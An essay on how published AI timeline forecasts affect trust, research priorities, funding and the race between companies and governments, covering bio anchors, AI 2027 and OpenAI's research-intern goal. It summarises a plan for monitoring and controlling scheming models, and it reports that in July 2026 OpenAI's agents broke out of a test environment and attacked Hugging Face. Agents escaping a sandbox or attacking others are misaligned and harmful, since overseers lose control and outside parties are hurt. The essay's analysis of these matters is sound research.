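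AI forecasts with late dates have already attracted scorn. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast with a median of about 2050, and a commenter complained that Yudkowsky now repeatedly calls people fools for believing such dates. Sceptics such as Marcus take the same risk. He wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was", a dated forecast with almost no room for error. He will be badly wrong if the AI Futures Project's latest forecast proves right.

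A date that is too early usually leaves time to rebuild trust before the danger arrives, while one that is too late is proved wrong just when people most need advice. If a missed disaster does a hundred times as much harm as a needless alarm, then up to 99 false alarms are worth raising to prevent one disaster. This holds only if people respond as well to the last alarm as to the first. If each false alarm drove away 5% of the remaining listeners, fewer than half would be left after 14.

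Refusing to give a date doesn't protect credibility either. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to publish timelines, and critics complain that his warnings can never be proved wrong. One of Alexander's readers compared predictions of dangerous AGI to the biblical verse about a day and hour that no man knows. Giving a distant date may not help much more. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) predicted that the limits would arrive within a hundred years, a deadline that is still decades away. Yet Recht groups it with Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted famines in the 1970s on a scale that never came.

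Publishing a numerical range seems to reduce trust very little by itself. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words rather than numbers. But the experiments tested present facts such as unemployment figures, and people may find a range as wide as Ord's far less useful than a range around a statistic.

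### A poll that could settle it

Pollsters could measure the effect by interviewing the same people before and after the date passes. They would ask a representative sample of people whether they had heard of AI 2027, what they thought it predicted, how much they trusted AI safety researchers, and whether they would support a particular safety law. If nothing dramatic happened, the pollsters would ask again in early 2028. Ord's fear would gain support if trust fell more among people who had heard of the scenario than among those who hadn't, and especially if it fell most among those who remembered it as a firm prediction.

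People who have heard of AI 2027 differ in other ways from those who haven't, so pollsters should add an experiment. They could randomly assign people to read a newspaper's account of the January delay, the authors' like-for-like figures, or nothing about it. Everyone would then read the same new warning from a different organisation, such as METR's report on Anthropic, and rate how seriously they took it. The difference between the first two groups would show how much of the damage comes from the reporting. Comparing both with the third would show whether one organisation's revision makes people take another's warning less seriously.

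The pollsters would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between them. That is affordable for a national survey, but they could not survey that many of the officials whose trust matters most. A survey of 200 legislative staff, split into two groups, would reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more, so researchers would have to interview staff as well. The first round of surveys has to take place before the end of 2027, because people who have stopped trusting a forecaster may not remember how much they once did.

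## Have forecasts changed what safety researchers and funders work on?

A forecast can also do harm by changing what people who already worry about AI choose to work on. The most detailed dispute about this is over a forecast date that critics consider far too late.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy put the median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI near 2050. Open Philanthropy is a foundation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) put the foundation's wealth at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. If the foundation relied on a mistaken date when making grants, it could have affected the whole field.

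### How the report reached 2050

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, more than doubling the economy within four years.

Her method compares the computation needed to train such an AI with the amount a developer could afford. It treats the chance of transformative AI by a given year as the chance that a developer could afford enough computation by then. The affordable amount grows as chips get cheaper and developers spend more, and the required amount falls as researchers find better algorithms.

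Nobody knew the required amount, so Cotra estimated it in six ways, each with an "anchor" in biology. She counted floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. (GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, took about 3 × 10²³ of them to train.)

| Anchor | Comparison with biology | Median operations needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
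| Short-horizon network | A model about as powerful as a brain, which learns within seconds or minutes whether it did well | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized model that has to wait hours or days for feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized model that has to wait weeks or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
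| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the remaining 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

Cotra made cautious assumptions about how fast algorithms would improve. A 2020 study had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier was halving every 16 months. She assumed a halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a fixed limit. For the medium-horizon network, the limit was a thousandfold saving, which would take 20 years with a halving every two years, or about 13 years at the study's rate.

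Cotra's report gave roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she raised that chance to 35% and moved her median to about 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, and less to events. She later gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, though for an easier milestone.

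*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) credits the report with foreseeing the present AI boom but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Cotra was still ahead of most forecasters. She expected companies to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest run of 2050 to cost only $300 million.

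### The objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the report in a 2021 essay on what he called "the trick that never works". He argued that brains and artificial networks use computation so differently that forecasters can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He said they could not derive a date from computing power without knowing how computation produces intelligence, which nobody knew. He later summarised his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false", adding that if she insisted on knowing which way her dates were wrong, they were too late.

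*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* explains the objection using rough estimates that multiply several guesses. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five. This method works for estimating the number of car dealerships because every guess has some connection to the facts. If one guess has none, the others can't correct the result. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, where nematodes (tiny worms) account for more than 90% of the computation. Alexander had answered that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the medium one alone gives nearly the same date. The essay replies that there is little reason to trust the middle figure either, because it came from the same process as the nematode figure.

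A researcher formerly at CHAI, an AI safety centre in Berkeley, said biological anchors were a bad way to predict timelines, but better than all the others. The researcher said that comparisons between natural and artificial designs had worked tolerably in a few cases where people knew the answer, but conceded that the written support for this was only eight pages long and that the argument was "kind of a crazy" one in absolute terms.

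Kokotajlo's experience supports both sides. He put his own inputs into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky thought this proved the method worthless, since a model that can produce 2030 as easily as 2050 only repeats the user's intuition. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. If he is right, Cotra's report helped produce one of the field's best-known early forecasts, even though critics blame it for late ones.

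### Did the late date control the grants?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* and invited insiders to prove him wrong. He had been telling people privately that, before ChatGPT, two beliefs controlled Open Philanthropy's funding: that AI was at least 30 years away at the median, and that the chance of it ruining humanity was no more than 10%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling MIRI, which he co-founded, to expect funding decisions based on roughly those beliefs.

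Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) was taken seriously at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's AI work from 2016 to 2022, called the report the forecast he found most informative. But it came with a request not to circulate its graphics widely, because its conclusions didn't yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

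The former CHAI researcher, whose centre had received Open Philanthropy money, agreed that Yudkowsky's two numbers, 30 years and 10%, fairly summarised what the foundation believed around 2020. But the researcher doubted that the numbers had much effect on technical grants, because almost everyone in the field prefers to prepare for futures with early and dangerous AI, where they think they can change more. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research had the same impression, and thought most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than those numbers.

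Shlegeris's best evidence dates from 2016, nine years before the dispute, when Karnofsky wrote that he saw more than a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. Karnofsky said AI would probably have been a focus area without that belief, but that the belief was important to making it such a high priority. Yudkowsky was therefore criticising the foundation for its median forecast, while its stated reason for spending the money was the chance that AGI would arrive early.

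Karnofsky conceded in the thread that his timelines might count as bad. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and he now gives it more than 50% by about 2031. But he had spent a lot of time asking what the foundation should do if transformative AI were ten, five or three years away. He thinks deferring to the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, and some wanted the foundation to give money away as fast as it could.

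Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He argued that funders who say the danger is remote but pay for papers just in case tend to get papers that do more harm than good, partly because researchers learn what the funders want to hear. But the former CHAI researcher remembered someone at Open Philanthropy refusing to share a belief so that grantees wouldn't adopt it.

He also pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy asked people to challenge its views. By his account, all the prize money went to entries arguing for later dates or lower risk. That looks bad in hindsight, although another commenter had the impression that the foundation wasn't excited by the entries. Two months after ChatGPT came out, the foundation published a report forecasting much faster progress. The timing might look like a response to ChatGPT making early dates respectable, but an engineer on the project said that the basic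 model existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release.

Yudkowsky's accusation had also covered effective altruists at Oxford. A researcher replied to the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* with eight median estimates of the year AGI would arrive, taken from a 2017 exercise with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The estimates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle value was 2034.

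The charge therefore looks weak on funding, though much of the evidence against it comes from people defending their own decisions or those of colleagues and funders. The report may have had more influence on people outside the foundation. The former CHAI researcher acknowledged that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, and *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* asserts, without saying which policies it means, that the report "probably made the EAs' policies worse".

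### Early dates need the same scrutiny

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that Cotra's dates had aged worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2017 Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In December 2022 he had written that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten (about 2028). The commenter admitted that both predictions were partly jokes, but thought it wrong to reward people for making only joking predictions instead of writing hundred-page reports. The commenter estimated that Cotra will have been closer than Yudkowsky if AI capable of killing everyone and running the economy arrives after about 2037.

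The same commenter named AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* as prominent forecasts that might prove much too early. If they do, Cotra deserves some credit for having pushed towards later dates. The evidence of 2026 has favoured the early dates, but the field has been too early before. Around 2017, some leading safety researchers argued for timelines of five years. The researcher who reported the Oxford medians says they were remarkably right about the importance of making models bigger but "obviously quantitatively too aggressive". Anyone who gave up a six-year project because of those timelines would have had time to finish it.

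### What Hobbhahn asked companies to prepare

Three months before AI 2027 appeared, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). He took his schedule broadly from Kokotajlo's forecasts, assuming that AI would be able to replace a top researcher at a leading company in 2027 and that each company would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers by 2028. He then imagined a company that believed this schedule, promised to carry out his plan and refused to delay by more than three months.

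He set two minimum goals. First, by the time AI can replace a top researcher, the company must protect its models well enough to stop most attacks by the most capable governments. Second, if the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers, they must be able to detect or stop it.

Because he allowed only two or three years, Hobbhahn assumed no scientific breakthroughs and no major treaties. His highest priorities were therefore methods that already existed in some form:

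- Companies should keep models reasoning in words that people can read and that reflect the model's real reasons. He would accept double the running cost for this in ordinary use, and five times the cost where the stakes are high.
- Every company should have a full team building monitors for suspicious reasoning and actions.
- If the reasoning becomes unreadable, companies should rely on control, which means safeguards designed to work even if the model is scheming.
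- Researchers should learn how often scheming happens in practice, for example by examining 100 million real responses.
- Security staff should get each new model about three months before customers do, so that they can use it to find and repair weaknesses.

He put fundamental research, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), in a lower tier. He wanted such work to continue but thought that "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet" if time was short. He also asked companies to publish detailed plans so that governments and academics could criticise them.

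This plan is a documented case of a dated forecast changing a researcher's priorities. Under it, effort would shift from one kind of engineering to another, and the total amount of engineering would increase. But the plan doesn't show what work anyone actually did. A February 2025 post about the technical research Open Philanthropy wanted to fund links to the plan, as does the announcement of a July 2025 contest for better safety plans, but neither link shows that funding changed because of the forecast's date.

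One reader noted that Hobbhahn's assumptions also excluded most policy work from the plan. If governments might respond in time, someone should be preparing explanations for senior officials and proposals for what to do once they become alarmed. Two people who both expect AGI in 2027 can therefore disagree widely about what to work on.

### Clark's steps with and without regrets

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential administration, and that this made him question the policies he had been recommending. He had supported outside testing of AI models, better government monitoring of AI's economic effects, more chip factories and power stations, and stronger security at AI companies. He called these "no regret" actions because they are useful whether powerful AI comes in 2030 or 2040.

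He thought they would almost certainly not be enough if it came in late 2026 or 2027. But steps that make sense only on a short timeline can do harm if the timeline is wrong. One of his examples was dramatising a specific misuse of AI, perhaps with a demonstration, to get policymakers' attention. If the misuse never happens, officials may ignore the next warning, and the demonstration may have given someone the idea.

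Clark's account also suggests that forecasts had not changed behaviour much by then, at least in his case. He expected powerful AI within a few years and had a senior position at a company building it, yet everything he had publicly advocated so far would be useful on any timeline. He worried that he had changed too little, whereas Holly Elmore complains in *Enough about AI timelines* about people who gave up good projects for faster ones. Both may be right about the people they describe.

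### Do early arrivals deserve extra effort?

Hobbhahn's plan makes sense even to someone who thinks a 2027 arrival unlikely, if preparing for early AI would do enough good should it arrive then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" to mean the good that a given effort does if AI arrives at a particular time. People deciding which scenario to work on should multiply each scenario's leverage by its probability.

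The usual argument for focusing on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early is that fewer people will have prepared and the danger of an AI takeover is greater, so each additional person can reduce that danger by more. Early on, safety researchers also have close ties to the companies that lead the field, which will be less useful if governments or new companies take the lead.

The case for focusing on later scenarios is that effort has time to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six. Slow projects, such as outreach to school students, support for politicians in junior offices and building a safety research community in China, would also do much more good by 2035 than by 2027. But by then governments and other donors may already be paying for the best projects,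 so extra money would achieve less.

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill of Forethought add a point they think others have neglected, that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. They each estimated the chance of a very good future, given no takeover, by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other failures, such as a tiny group seizing power or a catastrophic war. Each did this for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

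| Date of full automation | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 21% | 4.4% |
| 2035 | 27% | 6.8% |
| 2045 | 14% | 4.3% |

(Taylor's separate figures for 2045 multiply to about 16%, so the table in Forethought's note slightly understates her estimate.) Both thought an early arrival was more likely to let a few people seize power, and a late arrival was more likely to give China the lead. They expected a Chinese lead to concentrate power further.

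By these estimates, preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as preventing one in 2027. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points. If they think 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the threshold rises to between 2.6 and 3.1 points.

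Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start now probably pass the test and should concentrate on early arrival. Donors should look closer to 2035, because spending tens of billions of dollars well in two years is hard. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should consider even later dates. This is a more specific version of Ord's mixture of early and late bets, and it suggests the right response to a short forecast depends on whether someone has money or expertise to offer.

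These numbers are weak evidence. Taylor and MacAskill call some of them "illegible guesses", and say that on another day they might have rated the early scenario highest. Their estimates also differ from each other by a factor of four or five at the first two dates. The agreement between their ratios is more useful than the figures themselves, but it isn't independent evidence, because they discussed the question together.

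*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) questions the assumption that slow research loses its value if AI arrives early. People could use an unfinished research agenda to direct a capable AI, and without one they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. Hobbhahn similarly suggested that researchers might write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out. This argument applies only to research that AI can take over, and not to other unfinished work, such as training officials or building an inspection system.

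### In which direction, and by how much

The best-documented effect of a dated estimate is that it attracted funding. Karnofsky said in 2016 that a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years had raised AI's priority at Open Philanthropy. He said this long before anyone asked him to defend the foundation's record. His estimate was a probability over a wide range of years, so it is better evidence for publishing probability distributions than for publishing headline dates.

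Short forecasts seem to have redirected effort too. In March 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. One reason it gave was that AGI might plausibly come by 2030. The change probably steered some people into AI safety and away from other causes. The announcement came shortly before AI 2027 was published, so that scenario can't have been the reason for it. Hobbhahn's plan shows a similar shift within technical research, from fundamental questions to monitoring and control.

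There is less evidence for the claim that forecasts reduced the total amount of engineering. It rests on anecdotes like Elmore's, and people who swap a slow project for a quick one are still working, though they may be doing less good. None of these accounts shows how many hours or dollars moved in any direction.

It is also hard to separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the news behind it. When an impressive new AI model comes out, forecasters move their dates and researchers change their plans, but the researchers might have done so without reading any forecast. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision offers a way to separate the two effects. The group moved its dates later mainly because it had built a new forecasting model, and AI progress had not suddenly slowed at the time.

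A study could use that revision to test whether published dates affect planning. Researchers would collect grant decisions and project plans from mid-2025 to the end of 2026. Assessors who didn't know when each project began would then judge how many years it needed before it became useful. If people plan around published dates, projects should have become longer in early 2026 and shorter again after the forecasts of April and November. If people respond only to AI's progress, project lengths should have changed little in January.

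That window lasted only about three months, and many grants take longer to approve, so the study would also need an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign grantmakers to read a forecast with a median of 2028, a forecast with a median of 2035, or no forecast, then ask them all to divide an imaginary budget among the same twenty proposals. Comparing the groups would show how much money grantmakers move because of a forecast's date, and whether they take it from engineering. To find out whether forecasts bring people into AI safety, training programmes could ask every applicant what first led them to the field, and check two years later who was still working in it.

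## Do published dates speed up the race or prompt governments to act?

Companies and governments read AI forecasts, and their reactions can change whether a forecast comes true. Critics fear that early dates make companies and governments race harder, while many forecasters hope a frightening date will persuade them to slow down.

### How a forecast can change its own outcome

A self-fulfilling forecast helps cause what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton, quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024), described a belief that is false at first and comes true because people act on it. For example, a rumour that a healthy bank is about to fail can make depositors withdraw their money until the bank fails. A self-defeating forecast leads people to prevent what it predicts. Drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may take another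 route and leave the road clear.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both cases under the term performative prediction, which means a prediction that changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to any forecast with enough authority. In 1954 three other economists showed that a forecaster can allow for this reaction and find a prediction that will still be right after people have heard it, as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast.

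Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening, and a forecaster publishes that figure. People take precautions, which cut the chance to 30%. Across 100 such warnings, about 30 disasters happen instead of 50. The forecaster looks too pessimistic, although the warnings prevented about 20 disasters.

Now suppose that every ten points in the published forecast lower the true chance by four points. A forecast of 50% still cuts the chance to 30%, but a forecast of 36% cuts it only to 36%, which makes the forecast accurate. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would publish 36%, and about six more disasters would happen per 100 warnings than if the forecast were 50%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly concludes that forecasters can always find predictions that shape events and remain accurate, but that these predictions aren't always desirable.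 *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that in medicine, people often predict an illness in order to prevent it.

Forecasters who can influence an event can also score better by exaggerating. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a self-fulfilling forecast by moving the true chance part of the way towards the published one. Suppose it moves 60% of the way, and an event starts with a 50% chance. An honest forecaster says 50% and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says the event is certain raises its chance to 80% and expects a better score of 0.20. Few outside forecasters have that much influence over AI, but the head of an AI company might.

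### Forecasting what happens if nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues made their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If companies do slow down, perhaps because of the forecast, the prediction is void rather than wrong.

Adding the condition "if nobody stops" corrects the 50% forecast in the example above. Suppose the warning leads people to stop a dangerous project in 40 cases out of 100, and no disaster follows in those cases. Disaster follows in 30 of the other 60 cases, which is exactly the 50% forecast for when nobody stops.

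However, nobody can grade the 40 void forecasts, and the other 60 may be a misleading sample, because people are more likely to stop when the danger looks close. Suppose 50 of the 100 projects were heading for disaster, and people stopped 30 of those but only 10 of the harmless ones. Of the 60 projects that continued, 20 would end in disaster, or one in three. The forecaster would seem to have exaggerated, even though half of the 100 projects would have ended in disaster if nobody had stopped any.

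Lifland and colleagues are also campaigning to slow AI development. Their November update calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, nobody will find out whether a superhuman AI researcher would have arrived in 2027. They would gladly accept that, but critics who doubted the date could never prove it wrong.

People may also disagree about whether a slowdown was substantial. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), early signs of dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model led to further restrictions on August 7. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed.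 But researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, so the total fell by only about 2%.

A company could therefore announce a large slowdown while hardly slowing down. Forecasters could reduce the room for argument by defining a slowdown by a company's total computing power for AI research over several months. They could also publish the probability of a slowdown, which others could score even if the main forecast became void.

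### The charge that early dates feed the race

SE Gyges argued that AI 2027 would be right only by luck and called it a funding pitch for OpenAI. By Gyges's figures, OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024, spent about $9 billion and was trying to raise $40 billion more. Competition kept its prices low, so Gyges thought the spending made sense only if future research would make AI vastly more profitable. AI 2027 describes that future, with the fictional company OpenBrain worth $8 trillion by October 2027. Gyges wrote that an OpenAI employee could pitch trusting investors just by reading the scenario aloud.

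Gyges thought Kokotajlo had kept many of OpenAI's assumptions, though he didn't think Kokotajlo was promoting the company on purpose. Kokotajlo had left it over safety and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Gyges also thought the scenario put far too much emphasis on an arms race with China. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, while the American AI turns out well in one, so a reader could conclude that the safest outcome is for America to win.

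A defender of the scenario replied that this reading misses the story's central decision, America's choice to keep racing, which leads to disaster. The defender also cited a footnote in which Kokotajlo and colleagues mention people who present a recommendation as a prediction, hoping to make it come true. "We emphatically are not doing this", they wrote, adding that they hoped their story would not happen.

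The footnote is good evidence of what the authors wanted, but they couldn't control what readers took from the story. Even the hopeful ending can support a hawk's argument. The United States can slow down in that ending because it is a few months ahead, which suggests that a longer lead would be safer.

Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, made a similar argument with more sympathy for the authors. He mostly saluted their aim of frightening people into action, since Congress had done almost nothing about the risks of AI. But he thought they were probably speeding up the race they wanted to slow, for two reasons:

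- AI companies want people to believe that AGI is close so that they can raise enormous sums. When an outside group tells the same story, it helps them and draws attention away from the weaknesses in their claims.
- A plot built on conflict between the United States and China feeds the worst fears of hawks in both countries, who then give the companies more money and power.

Marcus also thought that early dates encourage short-term policies, such as export controls that China will eventually overcome, rather than research into AI that is easier to align. He thought talk of imminent superintelligence makes it seem inevitable and makes today's companies seem like the only ones that can build it. He preferred an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and had first proposed one in 2017.

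Some of his criticism has held up poorly. He multiplied eight 5% chances to argue that the scenario had about a 4 in 100 billion chance, the sort of calculation Yudkowsky warns against. AI has also improved much faster than he expected. He complained that the authors never considered working with China, but both endings include a deal between the two countries, though the one in the race ending is a sham, and the group later built AI 2040 around a real deal.

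However, his main argument doesn't depend on the forecast being wrong, because an accurate early date could attract investors and alarm generals at least as much as a false one.

### Whether the race had already started

Defenders of AI 2027 answer that companies and governments were racing long before April 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in their introduction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A commenter on Gyges's essay added that people who work on American policy had treated new technologies as contests with China for more than a decade. JD Vance held such views before he became vice president. During his 2024 campaign, the newsletter ChinaTalk reported that he strongly supported the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, as a way to end reliance on China.

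There is also a little evidence about investors. In an online discussion, someone worried that investors who didn't care about the danger would rush to fund powerful AI if they heard it was close. A researcher who had published a paper on the subject replied that they had worried about this before publication, but it didn't seem to have happened. The venture capitalists who took short timelines seriously mostly wanted to fund start-ups building products on existing models, because few had enough money to invest in the biggest AI companies. The researcher had also seen no jump in the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips.

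This is one person's impression, and the researcher acknowledged that the investors who got in touch might not be typical. It also concerns a different publication with a smaller audience. Overall, the evidence shows that AI 2027 didn't start the race, but there is little evidence on whether the scenario sped it up.

### What Vice President Vance took from it

Vance is the most famous reader of AI 2027. In May 2025, about seven weeks after it came out, the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him, having already interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast. Douthat and Vance mostly discussed immigration, trade and religion, and RealClearReligion's (2025) summary doesn't mention AI. But the episode listing for The New York Times' *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat* includes a segment on Vance's worries about AI.

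Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know", Vance replied. He wondered whether China would pause too, and whether Americans might otherwise find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Gyges considered this a complete failure for the scenario. Its authors may have wanted the White House to take a pause seriously, but they reached a vice president who saw a pause as a way to lose to China. Gyges thought that officials who have to choose between pausing and beating China will always choose the latter, and added that someone who wanted to turn officials against all regulation would present the choice in exactly that way.

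Another reader thought the vice president's willingness to even consider a pause was an extraordinary success for a single piece of writing, because American officials usually start from the belief that they must beat China. The reader also thought it was reasonable to ask whether China would stop too.

Vance's answer fits both readings, because nobody had asked him the same question before he read AI 2027. Before that, in February 2025, he told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Compared with that speech, "I don't know" sounds like movement towards caution. But Douthat had asked him to imagine AI getting out of control, which makes a pause much harder to dismiss. Vance had also brought up the arms race earlier in the conversation, so his worry about China wasn't simply a reaction to the question.

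The interview gives little reason to think that AI 2027 made Vance more hawkish, since he was hawkish already. It gives slightly more reason to think that the scenario made him take loss of control seriously. He said he needed to know whether China would pause too. The inspection technology in AI 2040 is meant to answer that question, though his remark may not have prompted it.

### How far the scenario travelled

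Lifland told Filan that AI 2027 had received more attention than he expected, around the 90th percentile of his predictions. Most of the attention was positive, even from some people who disagreed with the scenario. He thought many of the people now entering AI safety because of it understood the danger more clearly than they otherwise would have. But the title had drawn more attention to the date than the team expected.

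An effect on government is much harder to find. Sriram Krishnan was reportedly angry at having been misled, which suggests that a second person in the White House took the dates seriously. But neither his reaction nor Vance's interview is connected to a particular law or order, and no government appears to have adopted a policy or signed an agreement because of AI 2027.

In Europe, the scenario's authors had some contact with people who advise officials. CFG, the think tank that published the five futures in *Advanced AI*, used Kokotajlo's 2021 essay as one of four models for its own work and got informal feedback by talking to the AI 2027 team. It then chose a very different method. Its researchers wrote nine yes-or-no questions about the future, such as these:

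- Can AI speed up AI research at least threefold?
- Have the United States and China each launched a huge project, for example one costing more than $10 billion, to beat the other?
- Have at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, signed a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced AI?

Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types before choosing its final scenarios. This method lets officials consider a race and an agreement as separate possibilities, without assuming that powerful AI must come through an arms race. But CFG ruled out any arms race in which AI hadn't automated AI research, because it doubted that governments would treat AI as a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation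 would bring. If CFG is right, convincing governments that such gains are close could start a race.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training because of a security incident and tightened its rules for Astra because of evidence about what the model could do. The second decision worked like a capability trigger, and neither had anything to do with a published date.

### Dates that companies set themselves

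AI companies publish dates too, and they have far more power to make their dates come true. Dario Amodei expected "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in 2026 or 2027, meaning millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. As head of Anthropic, he helps decide how quickly his company tries to build it. The period he forecast has another year left, and people could argue for a long time about whether a given AI qualifies.

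OpenAI's dates are more specific. Sam Altman said in an October 2025 livestream that it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). He described these goals as the core of the company's research programme, so the dates were targets as well as forecasts.

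On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, according to its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported strong progress towards the 2028 goal.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the heaviest users spent over $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that it had much more computing power than before.

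These figures show heavy use, but not how good the agents are. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A person had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and those tasks are much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition. High-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' work. In his headline for *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, Cawley (2026) described the work as "menial tasks".

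OpenAI's announcement is still believable. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, had already told a reporter that summer that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. But OpenAI set the goal, defined "intern" and judged the result itself, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the target easily or barely.

A date like this is useful to a company even before it arrives. It gives investors an idea of when their money might start to pay off, which matters to a company that spends far more than it earns, and it helps employees decide what to work on first. It can also attract researchers who want to be there when AI begins to improve itself. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* describes a constant queue of young AI PhDs at OpenAI's conference booth, even though the company was likely to offer few internships. The queue shows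 that people want to work at OpenAI, but they might want to even if it had not named a date. The evidence for the fundraising argument is also limited, since it rests mostly on what the company stands to gain.

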